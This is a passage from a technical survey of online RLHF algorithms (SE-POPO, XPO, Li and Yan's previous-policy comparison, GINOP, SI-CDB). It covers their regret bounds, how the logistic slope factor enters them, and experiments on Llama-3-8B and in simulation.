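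This simpler term is close to XPO's. When β log(π/π_ref) is small, σ is nearly a straight line with slope 1/4, so the term is approximately a constant minus (αβ/4) · log(π/π_ref), which is XPO's term with a weight of αβ/4. In the first iteration of the experiments, α and β were both 0.1, which gives a weight of 0.0025, compared with 0.001 for XPO. The two terms differ substantially only once training has reduced a comparison response's probability by many orders of magnitude, because SE-POPO's term then levels off and XPO's does not.

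The comparison policy in the experiments also differs from the theorem's. Chen and colleagues sampled both responses from the current model and updated π_ref to the new model after each iteration. They did the same for XPO and iterative DPO, so that the three algorithms differed only in their training objectives. The main experiments thus compare the extra terms in those objectives, whereas in the theory the exponential disappears largely because the comparison policy changes.

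### Results on Llama-3-8B

All runs started from Llama-3-8B-SFT and trained for three iterations on UltraFeedback prompts, with a single 8-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. The table gives the results after the third iteration. The first three rows use the same judge as in training.

| Measure | Iterative DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on held-out prompts | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
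| Average reward on held-out prompts | −2.33 | −2.09 | −2.03 |
| Win rate on AlpacaEval prompts | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 36.1% | 38.2% | 40.1% |
| MT-Bench | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |
| Average response length on AlpacaEval | 2,257 | 2,346 | 2,358 |

SE-POPO comes first on every measure of quality, usually by a small margin. Its lead is largest on length-controlled AlpacaEval, where it scores slightly above the much larger Llama-3-405B-Instruct (39.3%). Chen and colleagues give more weight to the tests that use the same judge as training, because in practice the same people would judge the model before and after deployment. On these tests, SE-POPO's win rate is 0.3 and 0.6 points above XPO's, far less than the 3 to 4 points that Xie and colleagues attribute to the random seed.

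The tuning also favours XPO and SE-POPO, the two algorithms with an extra term. Chen and colleagues chose α by its results on AlpacaEval, the benchmark with the widest gaps, and DPO has no α to tune. They halved α in the second iteration and set it to zero in the third. All three algorithms therefore used the same loss in the last iteration, so any benefit of the extra terms must come from the first two iterations.

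On nine academic benchmarks the three final models are practically level, with averages between 59.0 and 59.1. SE-POPO has the highest score on four of them, XPO on three and DPO on two. (The paper's text has the last two counts the other way round.)

Both extra terms also make the responses slightly longer. Chen and colleagues explain that lowering the log-probability of comparison responses favours longer text. They expect POPO's full term to counteract this because it also raises the log-probability of the model's own responses. They could not test this expectation.

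### Testing the comparison policy itself

In a separate experiment that comes closer to the theory, Chen and colleagues ran iterative DPO without any extra term and varied only whether the second response came from the current model or the initial one.

| Second response from | Win rate, iteration 2 | Average reward, iteration 2 | Win rate, iteration 3 | Average reward, iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
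| Current model | 87.0% | −3.35 | 91.2% | −0.02 |
| Initial model | 86.8% | −4.09 | 89.4% | −2.63 |

The paper's table swaps the two rewards for iteration 3, which must be a mistake. Its main results give −0.02 for iterative DPO with both responses from the current model, and the discussion describes that pairing as the one that keeps improving.

In this order, the figures fit the argument about weak comparison responses. After the third iteration, the two models differ by less than 2 points in win rate but by 2.6 in average reward. The model still trained on comparisons with its starting point gained 1.5 in reward during that iteration, and the other gained 3.3.

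Lopsided labels may be only part of the explanation. Drawing the second response from the initial model also means that only half of the training responses come from the current model. Separating the two effects would require a comparison policy that differs from the current model but is about equally good.

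## Comparing each policy with the one before it

SE-POPO replaces its comparison policy about R times during training, and only at the end of a stage. An algorithm that Li and Yan published in September 2025 replaces it in every round. In round t, the learner draws one response from its current policy π_t and the other from its previous policy π_{t−1}.

### The update

After each label, the learner picks the reward function r_{t+1}, with values between 0 and R, that maximises

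L_t(r) + α_t · (J⋆(r) − E_{y ∼ π_t}[r(x, y)]),

and then plays the KL-regularised optimal policy for r_{t+1}. VPO has the same objective with a fixed calibration policy instead of π_t. Here the optimism concerns how much better the next policy could be than the current one, and the next comparison is between a response from each. The learner therefore tests the same difference that it was optimistic about.

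As with VPO, the DPO identity turns this rule into a single loss over policies. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a monograph that Li and Yan co-wrote, give it as

DPO loss + α_t β · E_{y ∼ π_t}[log π(y|x)].

The term works as it does in VPO, except that it pushes the policy away from its own latest version. If the learner starts each update from π_t, the zero average gradient that can occur at the start of VPO training therefore recurs in every round. Li and Yan report no experiments.

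Separate stages are unnecessary because any improvement in the policy carries over to the comparison policy one round later. An optimistic guess can temporarily make the policy worse, but the next comparisons test that guess directly.

The rule avoids the two stalls that motivated it. In VPO's bad example, with R = 5 and β = 0.5, suppose the current policy gives each of the two mediocre responses half the time. An estimate of 5 for the best response and 0 for the others then has an optimistic value of 4.45, while the reverse estimate has −0.20. VPO, with its fixed calibration policy, ranks these estimates in the opposite order. The next policy under the rule therefore gives the best response almost every time, and the person compares it with a mediocre one. In XPO's bad example, the policy soon splits evenly between the top response and the runner-up. If the next policy also gives only these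 two, the person has an even chance of comparing them directly.

Both responses come from policies whose regret counts, so counting the regret of both at most doubles the total, apart from the first round. Using the previous choice as the opponent is a slightly older idea. According to Ben Yahmed and colleagues, Xu and colleagues used it in 2024 for rewards in a kernel space, with a regret bound that grows at least as fast as T^(3/4).

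### The general bound

The theorem covers A responses and no prompts. If α_t never decreases and stays above A log T, then with probability at least 1 − O(T^(−10)) the KL-regularised regret is at most a constant times

A²R√(T log T) + Σ_t (AR log T)/α_t + A²R²α_T + (R + log T) · Σ m(y, y').

The last sum runs over pairs of responses in which y is better than y' by some gap Δ ≥ 0, and m(y, y') is the smaller of

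- e^Δ · α_T R
- (T · π_ref(y')/π_ref(y))^(β/(β+1)) · (α_T R)^(1/(β+1)).

Li and Yan write e^Δ as a ratio of probabilities too. They define a "human preference" policy that gives each response a probability proportional to e^reward, so e^Δ is the ratio of the two responses' probabilities under that policy. The minimum involves one ratio from the human preference policy and one from the reference policy.

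The first quantity reflects how hard it is to measure the gap accurately, since y' wins only about once in e^Δ comparisons. The second limits how often the learner compares the pair, since a policy that rates y' far below y rarely produces y'. The exponential factor matters only if the learner keeps comparing the pair. For example, suppose the gap is 10, β = 0.02, there are a million rounds, and the reference policy makes the better response a millionth as likely as the worse one. The first quantity is then about 22,000 · α_T R, and the second is 1.7 · (α_T R)^0.98.

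### Without a KL penalty

For β = 0 the second quantity is α_T R for every pair, whatever the gap. Setting α_t to about A log T + √(t/(AR)) gives a regret of order

(A^(3/2) R^(3/2) + A²R) · √T,

up to logarithms. No exponential remains, even in the additive terms. The exploration weight doesn't have to be exponentially small either, as it does in VPO's theorem.

A learner without a penalty always plays the response it rates highest. Once it has seen enough comparisons to rank a clearly worse response below a better one, it stops playing the worse one and does not need to learn how much worse it is.

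Li and Yan present this as the first online RLHF algorithm whose regret is polynomial in all problem parameters. SE-POPO already needed only a polynomial amount of data, but that guarantee implies regret of order T^(2/3), not √T.

However, the dependence on A is a serious limit. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for R = 10 falls below R·T after about 650 rounds with three responses, but only after more than a trillion rounds with a thousand responses. Much of this dependence comes from the sum over pairs, which treats each pair as a separate problem.

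### With a KL penalty

Adding a KL penalty means the learner must also know how large the reward gaps are, not just which response is better, because the optimal policy mixes responses in proportions that depend on the size of those gaps.

Suppose there are only two responses, β = 1, and the reference policy gives the better one 1/8,103 of the other's probability. The optimal policy gives the better response 50% of the time if the reward gap is 9 and 73% of the time if it is 10. As in the earlier example with these gaps, one nat of evidence to distinguish them takes at least 22,000 comparisons, and here there is no third response to form a more informative pair. The slope factor therefore applies to every algorithm in this problem. A bound for β > 0 can avoid an exponential in R only if it depends on the reference policy in some other way.

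Li and Yan's assumption provides this using two numbers, τ and M, both at least 1. If one response's reward exceeds another's by at least log τ, π_ref must give the better response at least 1/M times the other's probability. M is the mismatch from the example with the poor reference policy. The condition covers every pair when τ = 1, and a larger τ exempts pairs with similar rewards. Li and Yan consider the assumption reasonable because developers usually train the reference policy on answers written by people.

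Under this assumption the regret is at most

(τ + M^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2))) times a polynomial in A, R and log T.

The proof leaves τ multiplied by T^(1/(β+2)), but its last step drops that power of T. This is harmless for moderate τ. But a τ just above e^R would exempt every pair, so the assumption would hold for any reference policy, and the bound would again contain a factor exponential in R, now multiplied by a power of T.

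| KL weight β | Exponent of T | Factor above √T after a million rounds | M^β for M = 1 million | Extra data for a tenth of the average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.502 | 1.03 | 1.15 | 102 times |
| 0.02 | 0.505 | 1.07 | 1.32 | 105 times |
| 1 | 0.667 | 10 | 1 million | 1,000 times |

At the β values used for InstructGPT, 0.01 and 0.02, the rate is nearly √T, and even a very poor reference policy increases the bound only slightly. Li and Yan contrast this with drawing the second response from π_ref, where their lower bound grows in proportion to M as long as M is below e^R/2. At β = 1, the rate is substantially worse than √T. The last M^β value in the table is pessimistic, though, because the proof multiplies the leading power of T by only M^(β/(β+2)), which is 100 for β = 1.

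In an appendix, Li and Yan replace the assumption with a stronger kind of agreement, in which the reference policy must favour the better response of each pair by a factor of at least e^Δ/μ, for some μ. The exponent of T is then (2β + 1)/(3β + 2), or 0.6 at β = 1, and the bound has a factor of μ^(β/(3β+2)). A uniform reference policy satisfies the first assumption with M = 1, but may need μ as large as e^R to satisfy the second.

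### How the proof works

As in VPO's proof, the regret of round t splits into an optimism gap and an estimation error. The error is now

E_{y ∼ π_t}[r_t(y) − r⋆(y)] − E_{y' ∼ π_{t−1}}[r_t(y') − r⋆(y')].

The learner shows the person one response from π_t and one from π_{t−1}, so the proof can replace the average error in the estimated reward gap between such responses with the error on the actual pair. This adds a total of order R√(T log T) to the bound. In VPO's proof, moving from errors on the compared pairs to errors on the relevant pairs introduces a factor of e^(R/(2β)).

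The second step bounds how far a reward function's log-likelihood can exceed that of the true one. With high probability, the excess is at most order AR log T nats, minus half the sum of the reward function's KL divergences from the truth over past comparisons. Dividing by α_t and summing bounds the optimism gaps and gives the second term of the theorem. The same inequality limits how poorly r_t can fit past comparisons. Optimism can add at most 4R to r_t's value, which makes up for at most 4R·α_t nats of lost likelihood. So if the learner has compared a pair n times, the divergence for that pair is at most order α_t R/n.

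The third step handles each pair separately. The proof counts the maximum error for roughly the first α_T R comparisons of each pair, which produces the term A²R²α_T. The next part of the argument depends on whether the total number of comparisons n exceeds a multiple of e^Δ · α_T R.

If it doesn't, the learner has not compared the pair often enough to measure the gap well, and the proof charges order R for every comparison. It then has to show that n is small. The fitted probability that y' wins is at most of order α_T R/n, and the policy's odds of producing y' instead of y are the corresponding odds raised to the power 1/β, times π_ref(y')/π_ref(y). Apart from constants and a term of order √T, this gives

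n ≤ T · (π_ref(y')/π_ref(y)) · (α_T R/n)^(1/β).

Solving for n yields the second quantity in the minimum.

If n is larger, y' has won often enough for the labels to reveal the gap. The squared reward error is then at most of order R · e^Δ times the divergence. Used directly, the bound on the divergence would leave a factor of e^(Δ/2) in front of √n. Li and Yan avoid this by noting that r_t can fit the past badly only in proportion to the extra value it promises, and that this extra value is itself the estimation error. If S is the sum of the errors over a block of comparisons that doubles n, the result is roughly

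S² ≤ e^Δ · α_T R · S,

plus smaller terms. Dividing by S leaves e^Δ · α_T R, without a power of n. The second quantity also bounds this case, because the learner would not have compared the pair so often if e^Δ were much larger.

### Does a KL penalty force a slower rate?

Li and Yan conjecture that removing the exponential dependence inevitably makes regret grow faster than √T, with an exponent that depends on β. They reason that exploration serves mainly to learn what people prefer, while a larger β puts more weight on staying close to the reference policy. They leave open whether their own exponent is the best possible. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a proof or a refutation. Chen, Chi and colleagues restate the rate and describe it as a trade-off between reward and the penalty.

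The penalty alone does not slow learning. For bandits with numerical rewards, *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) gives bounds of order √(AT) under a weak penalty and logarithmic in T under a strong one. Logarithmic bounds also exist for comparisons, such as that of Wu and colleagues, but they still contain a factor exponential in 1/β, which fits the conjecture.

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) give the closest published result to a counterexample in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*. They prove regret bounds of order (log T)²/β for greedy sampling and √(T/β) for a learner that explores first and then commits to a policy. Neither bound is exponential in 1/β. However, they study general preferences and measure regret against the strongest opposing policy. They also assume that the features cover every direction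 and that the slope of the link function has a positive lower bound, which shrinks exponentially with the range under Bradley–Terry.

For β above 2, a short argument supports the conjecture. It uses two responses, a uniform reference policy, and a reward gap that is either Δ or Δ + 1. Each comparison gives at most ½ · e^(−Δ) nats of information about which gap is the true one, so no learner can reliably distinguish them in T = e^Δ rounds. The optimal policy chooses the worse response with probability about e^(−Δ/β), and not knowing the gap adds regret on the order of e^(−Δ/β)/β per round. The total regret in at least one of the two cases is therefore of order T^(1−1/β)/β, although R is only log T + 1. At β = 4 this grows like T^(3/4), so no bound of the form √T times a polynomial in R can hold.

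For β up to 1, the same kind of calculation suggests the opposite. Suppose the learner compares random pairs for N rounds and then plays the optimal policy for the fitted rewards. Let Δ be the gap between the best response and another one, and let p be the policy's probability of giving the other response. The regularised objective is flat at its optimum, so an error in the learner's estimate of Δ causes a loss per round of at most about p/β times the squared error. If the assumption holds with τ = 1, then p is at most 1 and at most about M · e^(−Δ/β), and hence at most about M^β · e^(−Δ) when β ≤ 1. The squared error is of order A² · e^Δ/N. The two exponentials cancel, which leaves a loss of order M^β A²/(βN) per round for each response.

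In some pairs, one response is so strongly preferred that the other never wins during exploration. The error can then be as large as R, but p is small enough to offset this. With N of order √T, the total regret is of order √T times factors polynomial in A, R, 1/β and M^β, and logarithmic in the smallest reference probability.

This is a sketch, though the lemmas in Li and Yan's proof seem to supply the missing steps. If it is correct, the conjecture is false for the small KL weights that developers use and true for β above 2. Neither argument covers β between 1 and 2.

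### Prompts and larger classes of rewards

Li and Yan state their algorithm for any set of prompts but prove the theorem only for the case without prompts, and they list the extension as future work. If the same P prompts recurred, a learner could run a separate copy of the algorithm for each, which for β = 0 would multiply the leading term by at most √P. But language model prompts rarely repeat, and the third step of the proof relies on comparing the same pair many times. With new prompts, that step would need some measure of how much one comparison reveals about another.

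The later extensions to general reward functions drop the KL penalty. SI-CDB, by Zhang and colleagues, allows prompts that change, and GINOP, by Ben Yahmed and colleagues, handles a fixed set of responses.

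## Choosing both responses near the optimum: GINOP and SI-CDB

In Li and Yan's algorithm, both responses come from the learner's recent policies, so they improve together. GINOP and SI-CDB, both from September 2026, also use this joint improvement. Their regret counts both responses in each pair, and their proofs depend on this.

### Low regret makes comparisons informative

Suppose the two responses in a round fall short of the best one by a and a'. Their rewards then differ by |a − a'|, which is at most a + a', the two-response regret of the round. A round with small regret therefore has a small reward gap, where σ is steep. The slope of σ is 0.235 at a gap of 0.5 and 0.197 at a gap of 1, compared with a maximum of 0.25. The slope can be as small as 1/κ only if the round's regret is close to or above R.

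This also limits how many uninformative comparisons a low-regret learner can make. If the total two-response regret after a million rounds is 10,000, then at most 10,000 comparisons, or 1 in 100, had a gap above 1. The rest had a slope of at least 0.197, however large R is.

Regret on the first response alone gives no such limit. A learner that always gives the best response and compares it with the weak response from the earlier example has zero reward regret, yet the slope is 1/22,028 in every round. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an algorithm should control the regret of both responses even if users see only the first.

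Two difficulties remain. First, comparisons become informative once regret is low, but the learner needs informative comparisons to lower its regret, so a proof has to account separately for the rounds before regret is low. Second, a small reward gap is not enough, because comparing a response with itself gives a gap of zero and the steepest possible slope but no information. The rule for choosing pairs must therefore select two good responses whose reward difference is still uncertain.

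### Earlier work on local slopes

Tracking slopes is a technique from logistic bandits. According to Zhang and colleagues, Faury and colleagues (2020) weighted each past observation in the covariance matrix by its own slope and obtained a regret bound of order d√T + κd². The method relies on self-concordance, which means that the slope of σ never changes at a rate greater than the slope itself. Slopes at two gaps one unit apart therefore differ by at most a factor of e, so a close estimate of a gap also gives a close estimate of the slope there.

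Abeille and colleagues then showed that the slope at the best action governs the leading term. For comparisons, that slope is always 1/4.

Di and colleagues applied the method to comparisons with linear rewards in RCDB-S, the second algorithm in their paper on flipped labels. RCDB-S keeps two covariance matrices. The first weights every comparison by the smallest slope, and the algorithm uses it to compute an upper limit on the reward gap of the pair just shown. The slope at that limit cannot exceed the true slope, so RCDB-S uses it as the comparison's weight in the second matrix, which determines the exploration bonus. The weight never changes afterwards, so a close comparison from early in the run, when the limit was still loose, keeps a weight that is too low.

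Without flipped labels, the two-response regret of RCDB-S is of order

d · B^(3/2) · √T + d²B²(κ² + Bκ), with B = R/2.

If an adversary flips C labels, the bound grows by dBCκ. The factor κ remains in this term because an adversary who sees each pair can reserve the flips for lopsided comparisons.

The MR-LPF algorithm in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) eliminates lopsided pairs instead of giving them less weight. It works with a fixed set of responses and assumes that the reward is smooth with respect to a known kernel, a function that measures how similar two responses are. In each round of a phase, it compares the pair whose reward difference is most uncertain. At the end of the phase, it drops every response that loses to another with high confidence. The first phase lasts √T rounds, where T is the total number of rounds. When T is a million,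 the phases last about 1,000, 32,000, 178,000, 422,000 and 368,000 rounds.

If the first phase is long enough, every surviving pair has a win probability between 1/4 and 3/4. The inverse slope is then below 6, and the algorithm uses 6 in place of κ from the second phase on. Kayal and colleagues state a regret bound of order √(ΓT), where Γ is the information gain. Γ measures the kernel's complexity and is about d for linear rewards, up to a logarithmic factor. They measure regret in win probability against the best response. Converting this to reward multiplies it by about 2R, which does not reintroduce an exponential factor.

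However, the first phase must contain on the order of κ² comparisons. Because it lasts only √T rounds, T must be of order κ⁴ or more, which is over 10^17 rounds at R = 10. The proof also has a gap. It uses the narrow confidence width of later phases for the second phase, although the only data available then come from the first phase, whose width contains κ. With the correct width, the second phase adds a term of order κ√(ΓT) to the regret bound. A preliminary phase of order κ²Γ comparisons before the regular schedule would solve both problems and leave κ² in an additive term.

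### How GINOP chooses a pair

GINOP needs neither phases nor explicit weights. In each round it finds the best-fitting reward function r̂ and the confidence set around it, and then shows the pair that maximises

r̂(y) + r̂(y') + ω(y, y').

Here ω(y, y') is the uncertainty about the reward difference: the most by which any two functions in the confidence set disagree about it.

In the earlier example, the best response, the candidate and the weak response have true rewards of 5, 4 and −5. Suppose the learner currently estimates these rewards as 4.0, 4.2 and −5. Across the functions in its confidence set, the candidate's lead over the best response ranges from −0.8 to 1.2, the candidate's lead over the weak response from 6.2 to 10, and the best response's lead over the weak response from 6 to 10.

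| Pair | Sum of estimated rewards | Uncertainty ω | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and candidate | 8.2 | 2.0 | 10.2 |
| Candidate and itself | 8.4 | 0 | 8.4 |
| Candidate and weak | −0.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Best and weak | −1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

GINOP compares the best response with the candidate, which is also the most useful comparison. The uncertainty about the gap between the weak response and the best one is twice as large, but GINOP does not need to reduce it. Once the uncertainty about the top two falls below the difference between their estimates, GINOP compares the response with the highest estimate with itself. This provides no information and, if that response is the best one, adds no regret.

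### GINOP's regret in one round

Write ω_t for the uncertainty of the pair shown in round t, and ρ_t for the average regret of the round, which is half the two-response regret. As long as the true reward function lies in the confidence set, replacing true rewards with estimates gives

2ρ_t ≤ r̂(y⋆) − r̂(y_t) + ω(y⋆, y_t) + r̂(y⋆) − r̂(y'_t) + ω(y⋆, y'_t).

GINOP could have shown y⋆ together with y'_t, and that pair's total was no higher than the total of the pair it chose. Hence

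r̂(y⋆) − r̂(y_t) ≤ ω_t − ω(y⋆, y'_t).

It could also have shown y⋆ together with y_t, so

r̂(y⋆) − r̂(y'_t) ≤ ω_t − ω(y⋆, y_t).

Substituting both inequalities cancels every term that involves y⋆. What remains is

ρ_t ≤ ω_t.

The regret of a round is therefore at most the uncertainty about the pair the person actually judged.

### How κ becomes additive

Let s_t be the slope of σ at the true reward gap of the pair. The slope is 1/4 at a gap of zero and falls by at most 1/4 per unit of gap. Since the gap is at most 2ρ_t,

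1/4 ≤ s_t + ρ_t/2.

Taking square roots and multiplying by 2ω_t gives

ω_t ≤ 2√s_t · ω_t + √(2ρ_t) · ω_t.

Now sum over all rounds. The left side is at least the total regret, written Reg. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the last term gives

Reg ≤ 2 Σ √s_t · ω_t + √(2 Σ ω_t²) · √Reg.

The regret appears on both sides, and solving for it yields

Reg ≤ 4 Σ √s_t · ω_t + 4 Σ ω_t².

The first sum weights each uncertainty by the square root of the slope. These weights match the information in the labels, so the sum grows like √T without a factor of κ. The second sum is unweighted. Past labels limit only the weighted sum Σ s_t · ω_t², and converting this to Σ ω_t² introduces a factor of κ in the worst case. But a sum of squares grows only logarithmically with T, so κ appears in the additive term.

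In the theorem, the expected average regret is of order

√(T · log N · D) + κ · log N · D²,

up to logarithms. N is again the number of functions needed to approximate the class, here measured through their log-losses, and D is a new version of the eluder dimension. Ben Yahmed and colleagues state the result for a fixed set of responses, though the inequality for a single round would hold just as well if the prompt changed each time.

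### SI-CDB and the coefficients 2, −1, −2

SI-CDB chooses its two responses one after the other. The first, y_t, is the response with the highest estimated reward r̂. The algorithm then searches over challengers y' and over reward functions r in the confidence set together, and picks the combination that maximises

2r(y') − r̂(y') − 2r(y_t).

This equals the challenger's estimated reward plus twice the amount by which r improves the challenger's position relative to y_t, up to a quantity that is the same for every challenger. In the example above, SI-CDB first chooses the candidate. As challengers, the best response then scores 4.0 + 2 × 1.0 = 6.0, the candidate scores 4.2, and the weak response scores −5 + 2 × 3.0 = 1.0. SI-CDB therefore shows the same pair as GINOP.

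When rewards are linear and the confidence set is an ellipsoid, the rule reduces to the leader and challenger from the section on linear rewards. Zhang and colleagues note that an unweighted covariance matrix gives CoLSTIM's form of the challenger's score, and a slope-weighted one gives the bonus used in RCDB-S. The general version needs no features. The coefficients of r sum to zero, so adding a constant to r cannot create false optimism.

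To see why the coefficients have these values, let r̃ be the function chosen along with the challenger y'_t. The algorithm could have chosen the true reward function and y⋆ instead, so

2r⋆(y⋆) − r̂(y⋆) − 2r⋆(y_t) ≤ 2r̃(y'_t) − r̂(y'_t) − 2r̃(y_t).

The first term on the left is the one that appears in the two-response regret, 2r⋆(y⋆) − r⋆(y_t) − r⋆(y'_t). Substituting for it leaves a single r̂(y⋆), which is at most r̂(y_t) because y_t has the highest estimate. Write Δ_r for r(y_t) − r(y'_t), the reward gap of the pair according to r. The remaining terms then combine into

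regret ≤ Δ_r̂ + Δ_r⋆ − 2Δ_r̃ ≤ |Δ_r̂ − Δ_r⋆| + 2|Δ_r⋆ − Δ_r̃|.

As with GINOP, the bound contains only errors on the displayed pair. The error of the best-fitting function appears once, and that of the optimistic function appears twice.

### Sorting rounds by their errors

SI-CDB's proof handles the circularity by splitting the rounds into those where both errors are at most a threshold u and those where at least one is larger. The threshold appears only in the analysis, and the algorithm doesn't identify which group a round belongs to.

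If both errors are at most u, the round's regret and the true reward gap are each at most 3u, so the two estimated gaps are at most 4u. The slopes are then all at least σ'(4u), which isn't small unless u is large, whatever the reward range. Converting errors in preference to errors in reward therefore multiplies them by only a moderate factor, and these rounds together contribute a term of order √T.

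In every other round, some function in the confidence set was off by more than u in its estimate of the gap. Even where the slope is smallest, its KL divergence from the truth on that pair is then more than u²/(2κ). Functions in the confidence set must fit past comparisons well, which limits the number of such rounds to order κ/u² times a complexity measure and a logarithm. Each adds at most 2R to the regret, which gives the additive term.

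A larger u makes the additive term smaller. With u = 1/4, the slope in the first kind of round would still be at least 0.197, and the additive term would have only one explicit factor of κ. But for linear rewards, Zhang and colleagues have a κ-free bound on the complexity measure only for very small errors, so they set u = 1/√κ, which is 0.0067 at R = 10. The factor κ/u² in the additive term then becomes κ².

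### Two eluder dimensions that adapt to the slope

Both proofs need an eluder dimension that does not grow with κ. The usual one grows because a large reward error can barely change the predicted preferences on past pairs with a clear winner, yet change them substantially on a new pair whose responses have similar rewards.

Bakhtiari and colleagues addressed this by localising the dimension, which the two September papers describe in different ways. Zhang and colleagues count a sequence of pairs only if the errors that define it, measured in KL divergence, are at a scale of η or below. For linear rewards they take η to be at most 1/(4κ), which keeps the relevant reward errors at most 1 even where σ is flattest. By self-concordance, the slopes under the true and the mistaken function then differ by at most a factor of e. These slopes appear on both sides of the argument and cancel, leaving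 a dimension of about d, up to logarithms.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues instead describe localisation as restricting the class to functions close to the true one. This adds a term to the regret bound for the number of rounds in which the learner's estimate lies outside the smaller class, and they criticise how Bakhtiari and colleagues counted those rounds. An estimate must be accurate for every action to lie inside the class, but Bakhtiari and colleagues counted only the rounds in which it was inaccurate for the action played. That number grows logarithmically. However, a learner that stops trying a poor action may remain wrong about it forever, so the correct count can be as large as T, which makes the bound useless.

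The objection appears sound, but it doesn't affect SI-CDB, whose proof sorts rounds by the errors on the pair shown and doesn't require accuracy on any other pair.

GINOP's alternative, the locally sensitive eluder dimension, builds the slope into the definition. Fix the true reward function and a tolerance ε. A new pair is independent of the earlier pairs if some reward function satisfies two conditions:

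- its KL divergences from the truth on the earlier pairs add up to at most ε²
- on the new pair, the slope at the true gap times the squared error in the gap exceeds ε².

The dimension D is the length of the longest sequence in which each pair is independent of those before it, with the same tolerance, at least ε, used throughout. A large error on a lopsided new pair now gets little weight, as it does on the earlier pairs. Converting between the two conditions introduces a factor of about R instead of κ. For linear rewards, D is of order d at every scale, up to logarithms. GINOP therefore needs no threshold, and its additive term contains κ only once.

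For kernel rewards, D is at most on the order of the information gain Γ, and GINOP's regret bound becomes Γ√T + κΓ³. This is worse than MR-LPF's √(ΓT) when Γ grows quickly. When responses lie on a line and the kernel is Matérn with smoothness 2.5, a common choice, GINOP's bound grows like T^(2/3) and MR-LPF's like T^(7/12).

### When does the leading term take over?

For linear rewards the two theorems give, up to logarithms,

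- GINOP: d√T + κd³, for the average regret
- SI-CDB: d√(BT) + d²B²κ², for the two-response regret, with B = R/2.

Both leading terms match the lower bound of order d√T in d and T. SI-CDB also improves on RCDB-S, whose leading term has B^(3/2) in place of √B. Ben Yahmed and colleagues contrast their result with earlier linear bounds that have κ in the leading term, but they do not mention RCDB-S, which had already removed κ from that term. For linear rewards, GINOP uses the same form of pair rule as RCDB-S, which adds a slope-weighted bonus to the sum of the two estimated rewards. One difference is that GINOP recomputes all the slopes from its latest estimate. GINOP's main advance is the extension to general reward functions.

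The table shows how many rounds the leading term takes to overtake the additive one when d = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Reward range R | κ | GINOP | SI-CDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5 | 910,000 | 820,000 |
| 5 | 150 | 230 million | 800 billion |
| 10 | 22,028 | 4.9 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^21 |

For R = 10, GINOP's additive term is 22 million. In a run of a million comparisons, the average regret can't exceed 10 million, so the theorem doesn't rule out a learner that gives the weak response every time. The SELM experiments used only about 61,000 preference pairs.

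The additive term also determines how much data a given accuracy requires. For an average loss of 0.1 per round, GINOP would need 10,000 comparisons if the leading term were the whole bound, but it needs 220 million with the additive term. For SI-CDB, the figures are 50,000 and 12 trillion. κ therefore still dominates both guarantees in any realistic training run with such a wide range of rewards. Removing κ from the leading term matters less in practice than whether a learner can avoid the additive κ, which is still an open question for large sets of responses.

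GINOP's bound is nonetheless a large improvement on κd√T, under which the same accuracy would take about 5 trillion comparisons. GINOP's bound is smaller than κd√T once T exceeds d⁴, or 10,000 rounds, for any κ. SI-CDB's bound falls below κd√T only after about 3 × 10^13 rounds.

These comparisons somewhat favor GINOP because its linear bound omits powers of the reward range that SI-CDB's bound includes. By the formulas in the proof, including them would multiply GINOP's leading term by about R/2 and its additive term by about (R/2)⁴, which moves the crossing at R = 10 to about 8 × 10^16 rounds. However, one factor of d in κd³ may be unnecessary, since it comes from a general lemma about eluder dimensions and the logistic bandit bound of Faury and colleagues has κd².

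Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is statistically as efficient as learning from directly observed rewards. This is correct for the leading term of the regret bound, and so for sufficiently long runs. In shorter runs, learning from preferences can be less efficient because its bound also has an additive term of order κ, which is absent when the learner observes numerical rewards.

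### GINOP in simulation

Ben Yahmed and colleagues tested GINOP on three kinds of reward function, each time with 30 responses, 2,000 rounds and 20 trials.

| Reward function | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with 10, 15 or 20 features | MaxInP, CoLSTIM, FGTS.CDB | GINOP had the lowest regret |
| Ackley function, which has many local optima | POP-BO, MaxMinLCB, MR-LPF | GINOP clearly beat the first two and was similar to MR-LPF |
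| Cosine of a linear function | NDB-UCB and NDB-TS, which use neural networks | GINOP had the lowest regret |

They attribute GINOP's advantage to its treatment of the slope, but no experiment varied the reward range alone. In the linear test R is at most 4 and κ at most 57, and in the cosine test κ is at most 9.5. The theorem doesn't explain the linear results either. With 10 features and κ near 57, the additive term is about 57,000, while no learner's average regret could exceed 8,000 in 2,000 rounds.

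The settings of the competing algorithms may explain part of the difference. CoLSTIM spent the first 300 to 600 rounds, or 15% to 30% of the run, on a warm-up whose length depended on the number of features. FGTS.CDB used the exploration weight from its theorem, and this weight shrinks exponentially as the reward range grows.

The Ackley test is better evidence. As defined in the paper, the function spans about 12 units over the 30 responses, so κ would be in the hundreds of thousands unless the experiment rescaled the function. The two methods designed to keep κ out of the leading term of the regret bound did best on this test.

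Kayal and colleagues had already compared MR-LPF with MaxMinLCB on restaurant ratings from Yelp, with 275 restaurants as the responses and a text embedding of the reviews as the features. MR-LPF had lower regret on this data and on all their synthetic functions. Its regret was high at first and dropped sharply at the end of each phase, when the algorithm eliminated poor responses. Zhang and colleagues report no experiments with SI-CDB.

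### Computational cost

In every round, both algorithms refit the reward function to all past comparisons and then search the confidence set. GINOP checks every pair of responses and, for each pair, finds the two functions that disagree most about it. With 1,000 responses, that means about 500,000 pairs. SI-CDB fixes the first response before it looks for a challenger, so it checks only 1,000 candidates and finds one function for each instead of two.

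For linear and kernel rewards, a matrix formula gives GINOP's uncertainty directly, and GINOP needs about as much computation as earlier methods. Ben Yahmed and colleagues leave efficient computation for general reward functions to future work.

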